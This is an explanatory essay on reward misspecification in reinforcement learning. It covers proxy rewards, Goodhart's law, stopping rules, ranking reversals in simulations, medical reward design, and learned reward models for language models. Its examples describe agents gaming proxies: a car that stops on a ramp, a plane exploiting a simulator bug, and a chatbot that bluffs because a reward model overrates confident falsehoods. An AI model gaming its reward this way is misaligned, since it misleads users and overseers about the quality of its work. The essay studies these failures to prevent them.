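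To prove this, Xu raises the value of one tied action by a tiny amount, then uses the equation that links values to rewards to find a reward function that produces the new values. This reward function differs from the original by at most 1 + γ times that amount, and it makes the chosen action the only optimal one.

Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, give a simpler example. An agent moves around a grid and earns c times its horizontal position, so it should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative. The best policy changes only when c crosses zero. They expect this pattern to be typical, with small changes to the reward usually having little effect on behaviour but occasionally changing it abruptly.

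As with the two delivery robots, a jump in behaviour causes little loss if the true reward is also close to the tie. In the three-state environment, changing x by 0.02 could cause a loss of 1.97 only because the proxy was already wrong by 1.98. The limit of 2δ/(1 − γ) depends on the proxy's whole error, so a small edit is not necessarily safe.

### Ties in language models

Xu applies this analysis to language models, treating the text so far as the state and the next piece of text as the action. Ties should be common because many wordings can express the same answer. A reward based only on whether the final answer is correct adds many more ties, because all responses with a correct final answer earn the same score.

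A common remedy is to reward the model for keeping some randomness in its choices. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's value and α sets the strength of the randomness. Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than Δ, the share of probability that moves between actions in any state is at most

Δ/(2α(1 − γ)).

This removes the jump, but the guarantee can still be weak. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it allows a reward change of 0.001 to move half the probability. A larger α gives a stronger guarantee, but the model chooses worse actions more often.

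Xu also trained models based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a model that handles text and images, using separate reward models for safety, human values and general tasks. Two of the models differed only in what he calls a slight modification to the safety reward, but they scored differently on a range of safety and human-value benchmarks. A third model, whose training data left out about 200 ambiguous prompts, also performed differently from the first. These results fit the theory but do not establish a jump, because Xu does not quantify the change to the safety reward and two training runs with identical rewards can also produce different models.

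Much of Xu's other evidence comes from reinterpreting published experiments. In one, the reward gave 1 for a correct answer and subtracted 0.0003 for every token, or short piece of text, by which the response missed a requested length. Xu describes the penalty as a tie-breaker, but missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, nearly a third of the reward for a correct answer. The model learned to control its length in response to a substantial incentive, which does not show that tiny changes cause large shifts.

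### Searching for the highest score

The more policies a designer compares, the more likely an error in the proxy has raised the winner's score. Suppose the true scores of the candidates follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance 0.25. The correlation between proxy and true scores is then 0.89. The true scores contribute 1 of the proxy's total variance of 1.25, so a candidate's expected true score is 1/1.25, or 80 per cent, of its proxy score. On average, the remaining 20 per cent of the winner's proxy score is error.

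| Candidates | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true score | Best true score available | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 1.54 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 3.24 | 0.34 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 4.86 | 0.51 |

A wider search makes the proxy score more misleading and increases the average loss, but it is still worthwhile because the winning policy's true score keeps rising. With independent normal errors, the designer should discount its proxy score but has no reason to stop searching.

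Rare, large errors change this conclusion. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a fault that gives it a proxy score of 10 and a true score of −5. Such a candidate almost always wins if it is in the pool. With 10 candidates per pool, about 1 per cent of pools contain one, and the winner's average true score is 1.31. With 100 candidates the average rises to 1.55, but with 1,000 it falls to −2.10, because nearly two pools in three contain a candidate that exploits the fault. A designer who checked the proxy on 100 random candidates would miss the fault nine times out of ten.

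Like random search, training favours whatever raises the proxy score. It can find faults in the proxy faster than random search, because each small step towards exploiting a fault may increase the reward.

### Features the reward leaves out

A proxy reward can omit something that matters even if it measures everything it includes correctly. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) study a world with limited resources in which the reward covers only some of the attributes the user cares about. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such proxy indefinitely makes the user's overall utility arbitrarily low. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that economists study a closely related difficulty, the principal–agent problem, in which one party designs incentives for another whose actions it cannot fully observe.

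Limited resources connect the attributes a proxy includes to the ones it omits. Suppose a delivery robot has 10 units of energy, and its owner's true score is ln(energy spent on speed) + ln(energy spent on care), where ln is the natural logarithm. The proxy counts only speed. At first the robot spends 1 unit on speed and 5 on care, and leaves 4 unused.

| Speed | Care | Proxy score | True score |
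|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.00 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 |

While the robot has spare energy, it becomes faster without becoming less careful, and both scores rise. After that, it can become faster only by being less careful. Between the last two rows, the proxy score rises by about 0.01 and the true score falls by 4.6. The limit of 2δ/(1 − γ) does not limit the loss here, because the omitted term has no lower bound and so no finite δ bounds the error.

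If care had only a limited effect on the true score, neglecting it completely could do only limited damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that the user can do better by using a reward that refers to the full state of the world or by updating the proxy over time. The robot's owner could let it use up the spare energy, then add care to the reward once deliveries start to get worse. This works only if the owner notices the damage early enough.

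Omitting something from a reward function can do harm even without competition for resources. Suppose a language model earns a reward for correct answers but not for following the requested format. A correct answer then earns the same reward in either format, so training does not favor the one the user wants. A small bonus for the right format can fix the problem, because the model does not have to give up any correct answers to earn it.

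### Goodhart's law and the edges of what is possible

The robot's true score rises and then falls as its proxy score increases. This is an example of Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Karwowski and colleagues looked for the pattern in simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random rewards, treated one as the true reward and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make ten proxies. For each proxy, they computed a series of policies ranging from nearly random to the best under that proxy. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true return peaked and then fell along this series. The effect therefore does not need a specially designed environment, but its frequency here reflects the random rewards and may differ for rewards that people write.

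The explanation uses the geometry of visit counts. Policies can be pictured as positions in a fenced field, where the fences mark the limits of what any policy can do. A walker follows the proxy reward, which rises fastest to the east, while the true reward rises fastest 60 degrees north of east. In the open field, each metre east earns 1 under the proxy and 0.5 under the true reward. Then the walker reaches a fence that runs 40 degrees south of east. Following it still earns 0.77 per metre under the proxy but loses 0.17 per metre under the true reward, because the walker is now heading 100 degrees away from the direction in which the true reward rises fastest.

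A training algorithm that always takes the steepest route upwards behaves in the same way. If it starts away from the fences and the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90 degrees, the true return always rises at first. At each new fence, the algorithm changes direction and gains proxy return more slowly, and the true return becomes more likely to fall. A smaller angle makes a fall less likely.

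### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues turn this picture into a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. The walker can safely continue as long as each metre travelled brings at least sin θ metres of progress east. The path is then at most 90 − θ degrees from east, and therefore at most 90 degrees from the true direction, so the true return cannot fall. In the example, sin 60° is 0.87 and following the fence gives only 0.77 metres of progress east per metre, so the walker should stop there. If θ were 20 degrees, the threshold would be 0.34 and the walker could go on.

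The same calculation applies to any two policies. Some reward within θ of the proxy reverses their order if and only if

[Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π′)] / distance between their visit counts < sin θ × length of the proxy reward,

where π is the policy the proxy ranks higher. (The length leaves out any part of the reward that gives all policies the same return.) For the two delivery robots, the visit counts differ by (2, 0.8), a distance of 2.15. With a written breakage cost of 2.4, robot A leads by 0.08, and a true reward only 0.8 degrees away can reverse the order. With a written cost of 1, A leads by 1.2, and it takes an angle of more than 23 degrees.

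In the experiments, the stopping rule prevented every fall in true return, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The rule stops as soon as the return under any reward function within θ of the proxy might start to fall, even if the true return would have kept rising. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

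The rule also requires visit counts, which are hard to estimate in large environments. It gives the best worst-case stopping point if each further unit of distance adds less proxy return than the one before. If this does not hold, training may stop at a poor point, but the true return still does not fall.

The guarantee depends more heavily on θ, the angle between the two rewards. The researchers could calculate it in the simulations because they had built both rewards. A designer who doesn't know the true reward has to estimate θ, perhaps from expert judgements or from the amount of data behind a learned reward. If the estimate is too small, training may continue past the peak, and the true return can fall as far as it would have without the rule. A very cautious estimate avoids this but gives up more reward, because as θ approaches 90 degrees, training has to stop at the first boundary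 that changes its direction even slightly.

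## Ranking reversals under hand-written rewards

Karwowski and colleagues drew the rewards in their simulations at random. Mistakes in hand-written rewards are less random. For example, people set a penalty too low or measure speed when they care about travel time. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied such mistakes in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote a true reward and a flawed proxy for the same task, trained agents on the proxy, and scored them under both rewards.

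### Nine flawed proxies

The experiments used four simulations. In the traffic simulation, the agent controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. In the epidemic simulation, the agent raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing rules each day. The other two agents fly a plane in the Atari game *Riverraid* and give insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

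Pan and colleagues sort the errors in their proxies into three kinds. A proxy with wrong weights includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. A proxy with a wrong measure represents the goal with a different quantity, such as average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right quantity in too few places or over too short a time. For example, a city that monitors traffic only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

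| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Kind of error | True reward as networks grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Measure | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Scope | Abrupt fall |
| Epidemic | Penalises health costs too little | Weights | No fall |
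| Epidemic | Ignores political costs | Measure | Abrupt fall |
| Riverraid | Gives movement too little weight | Weights | No fall |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Measure | No fall |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Measure | Fall without a jump |

For each proxy, the researchers trained neural networks of different sizes. The largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation. Larger networks tended to score higher on the proxy, but in five of the nine cases they scored lower on the true reward, and in four of those five the fall was abrupt.

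In these five cases, the large network's finished policy scores higher than the small network's under the proxy reward but lower under the true reward. The reversal is between fixed policies, so anyone who scored them after training would find it too.

The true reward fell for one of the four proxies with wrong weights, three of the four with a wrong measure, and the only one with the wrong scope. The sample is too small to show that wrong weights are safer, and the categories overlap. For example, ignoring political costs counts as a wrong measure here, but it is equivalent to giving those costs a weight of zero. The figures also do not estimate how often real rewards fail, because the researchers built all nine proxies to be wrong.

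### The car that stops on the ramp

In the clearest case, the agent controls a car that must merge from a ramp into highway traffic. The true reward favours short commutes, and the proxy favours a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slows the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. The average speed rose because the many cars on the highway never had to slow down, but the average commute became longer because the stopped car made no progress.

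An invented example shows how stopping on the ramp can raise the average speed and also lengthen the average commute. Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, and each has a kilometre to travel. If the ramp car merges, all 20 travel at 18 metres per second and arrive after about 56 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 20 metres per second and arrive after 50 seconds. The average speed is then (19 × 20 + 0)/20 = 19 metres per second, up from 18. But if the stopped car takes 300 seconds to arrive, the average commute is (19 × 50 + 300)/20 = 62.5 seconds, up from about 56. Longer waits raise the average commute without limit, although one stopped car can lower the average speed by at most a twentieth.

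Pan and colleagues call this kind of abrupt change a phase transition. An evaluator who had tested only small networks would have seen policies that did reasonably well under both rewards, and would not have predicted the stopped car by extending the trend to larger networks.

The epidemic agent changed its behaviour in a similar way when its reward left out politics. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This was good for health and the economy, but the restrictions were strict when the public could see few signs of infection, which the true reward penalises as politically damaging.

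### Other ways to make an agent more capable

A larger network does not always make a more capable agent, so the researchers also varied three other factors, including training time. When they trained *Riverraid* agents for longer on the proxy that underweights smooth movement, proxy and true reward rose together at first, and then the true reward fell. The same proxy caused no fall when only the network size changed, so "no fall" in the table does not mean that a proxy is safe.

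In the traffic simulation, the agent's chosen acceleration was rounded to the nearest multiple of a fixed amount. Reducing that amount gave the agent finer control, which left the proxy score roughly constant but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, more random testing gave the agent better information, but the proxy score stayed similar and the true reward fell slightly. In both experiments, policies with nearly equal proxy scores differed in true reward, so a loss can go unnoticed even when the worse policy does not score clearly higher on the proxy.

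### Why correlation gave little warning

Pan and colleagues tested whether these failures occurred because the proxies had little to do with the true rewards. They took a policy from the first 1 per cent of training and the policy with the highest proxy score, ran each 30 times, and correlated the two rewards across the runs. The correlation was lower for the trained policy but still high in most cases. Among the cases they tested, only the proxy that used average speed at the merge had a negative correlation. The pairs of rewards with the highest correlations showed no harmful optimisation and the negatively correlated ones showed the most, but the true reward also fell in some cases with a clear positive correlation.

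This correlation compares repeated runs of one policy, whereas a ranking compares different policies. In the example of the two delivery robots, suppose robot A always makes 10 deliveries and only the number of items it breaks, b, varies. Its daily score is 10 − 2.4b with a breakage penalty of 2.4 and 10 − 10b with a penalty of 10, so the two scores correlate perfectly across A's days. The same is true for robot B. Yet A ranks above B at a penalty of 2.4 and below it at a penalty of 10, so the designer has to compare scores across policies to learn about the ranking.

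### Harmless proxies and debatable true rewards

In *Riverraid*, the true reward is the game score, which the player normally raises by destroying enemies. The proxy with a shooting penalty instead rewards the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Although this proxy looks badly wrong, both rewards rose with network size, because larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. The two rewards were therefore aligned on the policies that training produced, though not on every possible policy. Some agents earned a high proxy reward without flying anywhere, by exploiting a simulator bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while time keeps running.

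The insulin case raises a different difficulty, because the researchers had to decide which reward was the true one. They used the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar as the proxy and the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money as the true reward. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. The experiment priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 extra units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. A doctor might reasonably choose that treatment anyway. The two rewards rank the policies differently, but whether this is a failure of the proxy depends on whose preferences define the true reward.

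### Looking for reversals without the true reward

Outside a simulation, the designer usually cannot score policies under the true reward. Pan and colleagues therefore tested whether detectors could identify a harmful policy by comparing it with a trusted one that people have checked and found acceptable. The detectors measure how differently the two policies would act in the situations that the suspect policy reaches.

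The researchers assembled 74 policies in five test sets, and one of them labelled 38 of the policies as problematic based on their true reward. They scored each detector by how often it rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. A detector that averaged the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common measure of difference, scored 89 per cent in the traffic bottleneck but 45 per cent in the epidemic. Another, which used the spread of a related measure, scored 88 per cent in the epidemic but 57 per cent for the traffic proxy with the wrong scope. Every detector reported fell below 60 per cent in at least one test set. A policy can differ from the trusted one because it is better, so difference alone is weak evidence of harm.

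Later work found similar faults in the rewards in standard benchmarks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Of 67 trained policies for walking and crawling, 9 scored above 75 per cent on the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all 9 unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and these scored about as well. Because these two policies were not trained, their scores show that the problem lies in the reward itself and not just in the learning algorithm, since the reward gives high scores to robots that neither walk nor crawl as a person would.

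In another benchmark, a simulated robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the task reward but poorly on a second reward that represents human preferences. Under this policy, the robot at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. These examples show that bad behaviour can score highly, but showing a ranking reversal also requires a policy that behaves better and scores lower.

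### Transfers to intensive care

Anyone writing a medical reward has to assign numbers to outcomes that have no obvious numerical value. *Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) studies when a hospital should move a patient from an ordinary ward to intensive care before the patient's condition collapses. Its model is based on about 175,000 stays at 21 Californian hospitals and gives each patient a severity score from 1 to 10. Under fairly general assumptions, the best policy in the model is to transfer every patient at or above a threshold score. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 cuts the share of patients transferred early from 27.1 to 10.2 per cent.

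The model's reward gives 250 points to a patient who recovers on the ward, 190 to one who recovers after an early transfer, and 160 to one who recovers after collapsing on the ward, with all three values multiplied by the same factor. The researchers could justify the order of these numbers but not their exact values. They also looked for a robust policy, the one with the best worst-case return across a set of plausible probabilities for how patients' conditions change.

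To see how much the reward mattered, the study varied the points for recovery on the ward from 240 to 260 and simulated a whole hospital under the best robust policy for each value. The results below use the narrowest set of plausible probabilities.

| Points for recovery on the ward | Worst-case mortality | Worst-case intensive-care occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 4.78% | 75.4% |
| 245 | 5.11% | 73.95% |
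| 250 | 5.11% | 73.95% |
| 255 | 5.57% | 72.33% |
| 260 | 5.57% | 72.33% |

Grand-Clément and colleagues give 4 and 8 as the best robust thresholds at the two ends of this range. They describe the range in the text as the points for recovery after an early transfer, but in the table as the points for recovery on the ward. The table also implies fewer transfers as the points rise, which is the opposite of what the text implies. The table's direction makes sense because a higher reward for recovering on the ward makes waiting more attractive.

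An 8 per cent change in one number was therefore enough to replace the top-ranked fixed threshold policy, but each threshold's effect on the hospital hardly changed. At 245 and 250 points, the best threshold is 5, and mortality and occupancy are the same. They could have differed, because the worst-case probabilities depend on the reward and were different in the two runs.

The contrast arises because changing the reward does not change each policy's visit counts. A hospital can therefore simulate each threshold once and show doctors the resulting deaths and occupied beds. The doctors can then discuss whether lower mortality justifies fuller intensive-care units, instead of arguing over whether a recovery should earn 240 or 260 points. Without an agreed true reward, no threshold can be judged the wrong choice.

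Errors in the probabilities are more serious because they change the outcomes themselves. The probabilities in the narrowest set vary by only around one in ten thousand, but the worst case in that set raised mortality by 18 to 23 per cent. With probabilities drawn at random from their confidence intervals instead, mortality differed from the original estimate by less than 4 per cent on average.

### Survival and health scores in sepsis

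Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and too much of either can cause harm. Researchers use hospital records to train agents that recommend doses, because experimenting on patients would be unethical.

A reward for survival is the obvious choice, but the agent receives it only at the end of a patient's stay. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes two common approaches. Komorowski and colleagues gave 100 points for survival after 90 days and −100 for death. Raghu and colleagues gave 15 for survival and −15 for death at the end of the stay, and added smaller rewards during it based on blood lactate and on SOFA, a clinical score of organ failure.

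Potential shaping can add intermediate rewards without changing the ranking, but this reward formula does not have the required form. One term multiplies a weight by tanh(change in lactate), which flattens out for large changes. Suppose the weight is −1 and a patient's lactate rises by 2 in one step, then falls by 1 in each of the next two. Without discounting, potential shaping would add nothing in total because lactate returns to its starting value. The tanh term adds −0.96 + 0.76 + 0.76 = 0.56, so a sudden deterioration followed by a slow recovery earns more than staying stable.

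The policy that Raghu and colleagues trained recommended lower doses for severely ill patients. The reward and the patient records are both possible causes. Doctors nearly always treat severe sepsis aggressively, and those patients have high SOFA scores, which the reward penalises. The records therefore showed treatment followed by low rewards, with no examples of what happens to such patients without treatment. Riachi and colleagues link the low doses to this missing data as well as to the reward.

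*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) compared two versions of a reward more directly, using data from 21,189 intensive-care stays. One gave 1 for discharge and −1 for death. The other added a reward whenever a computer model's estimate of the patient's risk of death fell, and a penalty whenever it rose.

| | Survival only | With changes in estimated risk |
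|---|---|---|
| Average fluid recommended per four hours | 485 mL | 419 mL |
| Share of doctors' actions judged inferior | 69.9% | 64.0% |

The additional reward lowered the recommended fluid by 13.6 per cent and brought the recommendations closer to what doctors did. Agreement with doctors does not show that patients would do better. The risk estimates are also imperfect. At the threshold Liu and colleagues examined, only about a third of the patients the model flagged as likely to die actually did.

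The added reward can also change the ranking. Without discounting, the intermediate risk estimates cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so only the last estimate before discharge or death affects the comparison. Raising the average of that last estimate by 0.1 lowers a policy's average return as much as 5 more deaths per 100 patients would, since each death instead of a discharge reduces the return by 2 points. A policy that saves slightly more lives but discharges patients in a worse state could therefore drop in the ranking.

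The published figures show that training produced a different policy, but not that the two rewards rank the two policies in opposite orders. Showing that would require scoring both policies under both rewards. The smaller share of inferior actions doesn't show it either, because Liu and colleagues count an action as inferior only when the difference is statistically significant, so an action can drop out of the count and still rank lower.

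In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) used a reward of 100 points for survival and nothing otherwise. They kept this reward fixed and varied the time between decisions from one to eight hours. Policies trained with one- or two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall, although this depended on the training method.

Even such a simple reward can produce two rankings of the same policies, depending on the discount factor. Sun and Tang trained with a factor of 0.99 and evaluated with a factor of 1. In evaluation, only the chance of survival matters. In training, 100 points are worth 82 after 20 steps and 45 after 80. An 80-hour stay has 20 four-hour steps or 80 one-hour steps, so shorter steps reduce the value of a late recovery unless the designer adjusts the discount factor.

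A large difference between rewards can also have little effect. Riachi and colleagues discuss a study by Yu and colleagues on when to take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative to give. One reward weighted seven considerations equally, and the other used very different weights inferred from doctors' decisions. The resulting policies matched the doctors' sedative doses 53.5 and 54.2 per cent of the time. Randomly chosen weights led to much lower agreement. The considerations may overlap, since a failed attempt to remove the ventilator also disturbs the patient's vital signs and lengthens their time on the machine.

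### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Many designers write a reward, train a policy, and adjust the reward until they like the result. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found this practice in all eight driving publications whose authors described their reward design. A reward adjusted this way may suit one training set-up and fail in another.

A reward that matches the task exactly often gives 1 for success and 0 otherwise, which makes learning difficult, so experts replace it with one that gives more frequent feedback. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues confirmed through computational experiments that such a reward can be overfit to a learning algorithm and its settings. They then observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions and again found signs of overfitting. The experts also tended to judge each action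 separately by how good it was in its situation, whereas the agent maximises the total reward over many steps.

Suppose a designer gives a delivery robot 10 points for handing over a parcel, which ends the run, and 0.5 for each step it spends beside the customer's door. A delivery earns 20 times as much as one step of waiting, but a robot that waits at the door forever earns a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − γ), which is 5 at a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. If the designer tuned the reward at 0.9, where the robot would deliver parcels, a colleague who reused it at 0.99 could get a robot that never delivers them.

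In this example, changing the discount factor changes the order of the two fixed policies because the discount factor is part of what defines the ranking. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the algorithm leaves the expected return of every fixed policy the same and can change only the policy that training finds. If the new policy exploits a fault in the reward, the ranking was already wrong and the old set-up did not reveal the error. The findings on overfitting therefore do not by themselves show that a ranking has changed.

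Language models can now carry out the trial-and-error loop automatically, but they face the same difficulty. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a run where a language model wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. After a million training steps on each, the best policy succeeded 89 per cent of the time and the worst never did. The reward that produced the failed policy may still rank policies well. For example, a reward of 1 for pressing the button and 0 otherwise can rank the successful policy above the failed one, but an agent that never presses the button by chance would learn nothing from it. To distinguish poor ranking from poor training, a designer can save all eight finished policies and score each one under all eight rewards. A reward that scores the 89 per cent policy above the failed one gets that comparison right, even if training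 on it went badly.

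## Ranking errors from learned rewards and automatic scoring

A designer who cannot put numbers on good behaviour can ask people to compare examples of behaviour, then fit a reward function to their choices. Developers of language models do this routinely. In that case, the policy is the language model and each complete answer receives one reward, so the expected return is the average reward over prompts and answers. The designer no longer sets the weights by hand, but the learned reward depends on which examples people compared and on assumptions about how people choose.

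### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The data consist of prompts with two answers each, one of which a person or a program has marked as better. A reward model r gives every answer a score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard method, which uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn two scores into the probability that answer 1 is the better one:

P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)].

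Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the loss log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)) for each pair. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the predicted probability of the recorded choice is 73 per cent and the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the loss is 1.31.

Only differences between scores for the same prompt matter here. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no prediction. It doesn't change the policy ranking either, because policies don't choose their prompts.

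Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs it orders correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that current benchmarks focus mostly on this measure. Ranking accuracy is convenient because it needs only labelled pairs, not the true reward.

In most of RewardBench 2's 1,865 test items, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when there are only two answers. Scores from the two formats are therefore not comparable. If the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed, a reward model that orders 90 per cent of pairs correctly will pick the right answer out of four about 78 per cent of the time.

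### High accuracy with the wrong order of policies

Suppose a chatbot can give a good answer, a poor answer, or a bluff, which is long, confident and false. The reward model scores the good and poor answers correctly but overrates the bluff.

| Answer | True reward | Learned reward | Share of test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Poor | 0 | 0 | 49.9% |
| Bluff | −1 | 2 | 0.1% |

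If each test pair consists of two random answers of different kinds, nearly all the pairs compare a good answer with a poor one. The reward model ranks these pairs correctly and every pair containing a bluff incorrectly, so its accuracy is 99.6 per cent.

In a hypothetical comparison, chatbot A gives good answers 80 per cent of the time and poor ones otherwise, so it scores 0.8 under both the true and learned rewards. Chatbot B gives good answers half the time and bluffs the other half. Its true score is 0, but its learned score is 1.5, so the reward model ranks B first.

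The test rarely contains the answers that distinguish the two chatbots. If bluffs made up a tenth of the test answers, and good and poor answers 45 per cent each, the same reward model would be 69 per cent accurate. Training tends to produce chatbots like B because, as Wang and colleagues point out, strong optimisation moves a policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data.

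Even a reward model with 100 per cent ranking accuracy can put policies in the wrong order. Suppose poor, fair and excellent answers are truly worth 0, 1 and 1.5, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3, which preserves their order. A chatbot that always gives fair answers has a true average of 1, and one that alternates between excellent and poor answers has a true average of 0.75. The reward model gives them averages of 1 and 1.5, so it ranks the worse chatbot higher. A policy's score is an average, so it depends on the distances between rewards, which ranking accuracy doesn't measure.

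### Low training error and large regret

A reward model can have a low average error on its data while the policy trained on it has high regret. Fluri and colleagues (2024) call this an error–regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, however small, some realistic data distributions still allow a mismatch.

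A short calculation shows how both can be true. Let D(y) be the share of answer y in the data, π(y) the probability that the policy gives it, and δ the average size of the reward error over the data. The error in the policy's expected return is at most

Σ π(y)·|error(y)| = Σ D(y)·|error(y)|·[π(y)/D(y)] ≤ δ × the largest ratio π(y)/D(y).

If every answer has a share of at least p in the data, this ratio is at most 1/p. The regret of the policy that maximises the learned reward is then at most 2δ/p, by the same argument as for the limit of 2δ/(1 − γ). For fixed p, the regret approaches zero as δ does.

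In the chatbot example, the learned reward is wrong on only 0.1 per cent of answers, by 3 points, so δ = 0.003. With p = 0.001, the limit on regret is 6, which is uninformative because true scores range from −1 to 1 and regret therefore cannot exceed 2. The policy that maximises the learned reward always bluffs and has this maximum regret. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, δ would have to be below 0.00005, sixty times smaller. A language model can produce so many different answers that most have a share far below one in a thousand.

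*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound with a similar structure for a fixed policy. One term is the square root of the reward model's training loss, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the policy. A second term accounts for the limited number of test prompts and answers, and a third for the error from clipping an estimate used in regularisation.

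Regularisation is the usual remedy for a policy that moves too far from the data. Instead of maximising the learned reward alone, training maximises

average learned reward − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where π_ref is the language model before training, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from it. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). If the original chatbot gives answers in the same proportions as the test data, the results are as follows.

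| β | Good answers | Bluffs | Learned score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 77% | 23% | 1.22 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 98% | 1.98 | −0.96 |

A strong penalty keeps bluffs rare because they were rare to begin with. As β falls, the exponential factor outweighs their low initial probability, and bluffs become more common than good answers when β reaches about 0.16.

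A safe β therefore depends on the size of an error the designer has not seen. If the reward model gave bluffs 5 points instead of 2, its ranking accuracy would still be 99.6 per cent, because no pair would change order. But at β = 0.5, which worked best in the table, the chatbot would bluff 84 per cent of the time. Fluri and colleagues also find that regularisation does not remove the mismatch in general.

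### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, without asking them to compare options. It requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the person's reward leads to their actions. The simplest model assumes the person always acts optimally. Another common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes the person is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes makes mistakes.

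A slightly wrong assumption about how someone makes choices can reverse the preference inferred from them. Suppose a woman takes a prize worth 5 to her now instead of one worth 12 to her in 50 steps. She discounts by a factor of 0.98 per step, so the later prize is worth 12 × 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 4.4 to her now. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and optimal choice concludes that the later prize must be worth less than 5/0.99⁵⁰, or about 8.3, when she receives it. If he then has to choose for her between that prize and another worth 10 to her, both available immediately, he will pick the one worth 10 even though she would prefer the one worth 12.

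Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor can lead inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward that ranks policies very differently from the true reward. They measure the gap between the two rewards on a scale from 0, for identical policy rankings, to 1, for opposite rankings. If the discount factor is wrong, inverse reinforcement learning cannot guarantee a gap below 0.5, which is roughly the gap between two unrelated rewards. The result holds for models of behaviour including optimal and Boltzmann-rational, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

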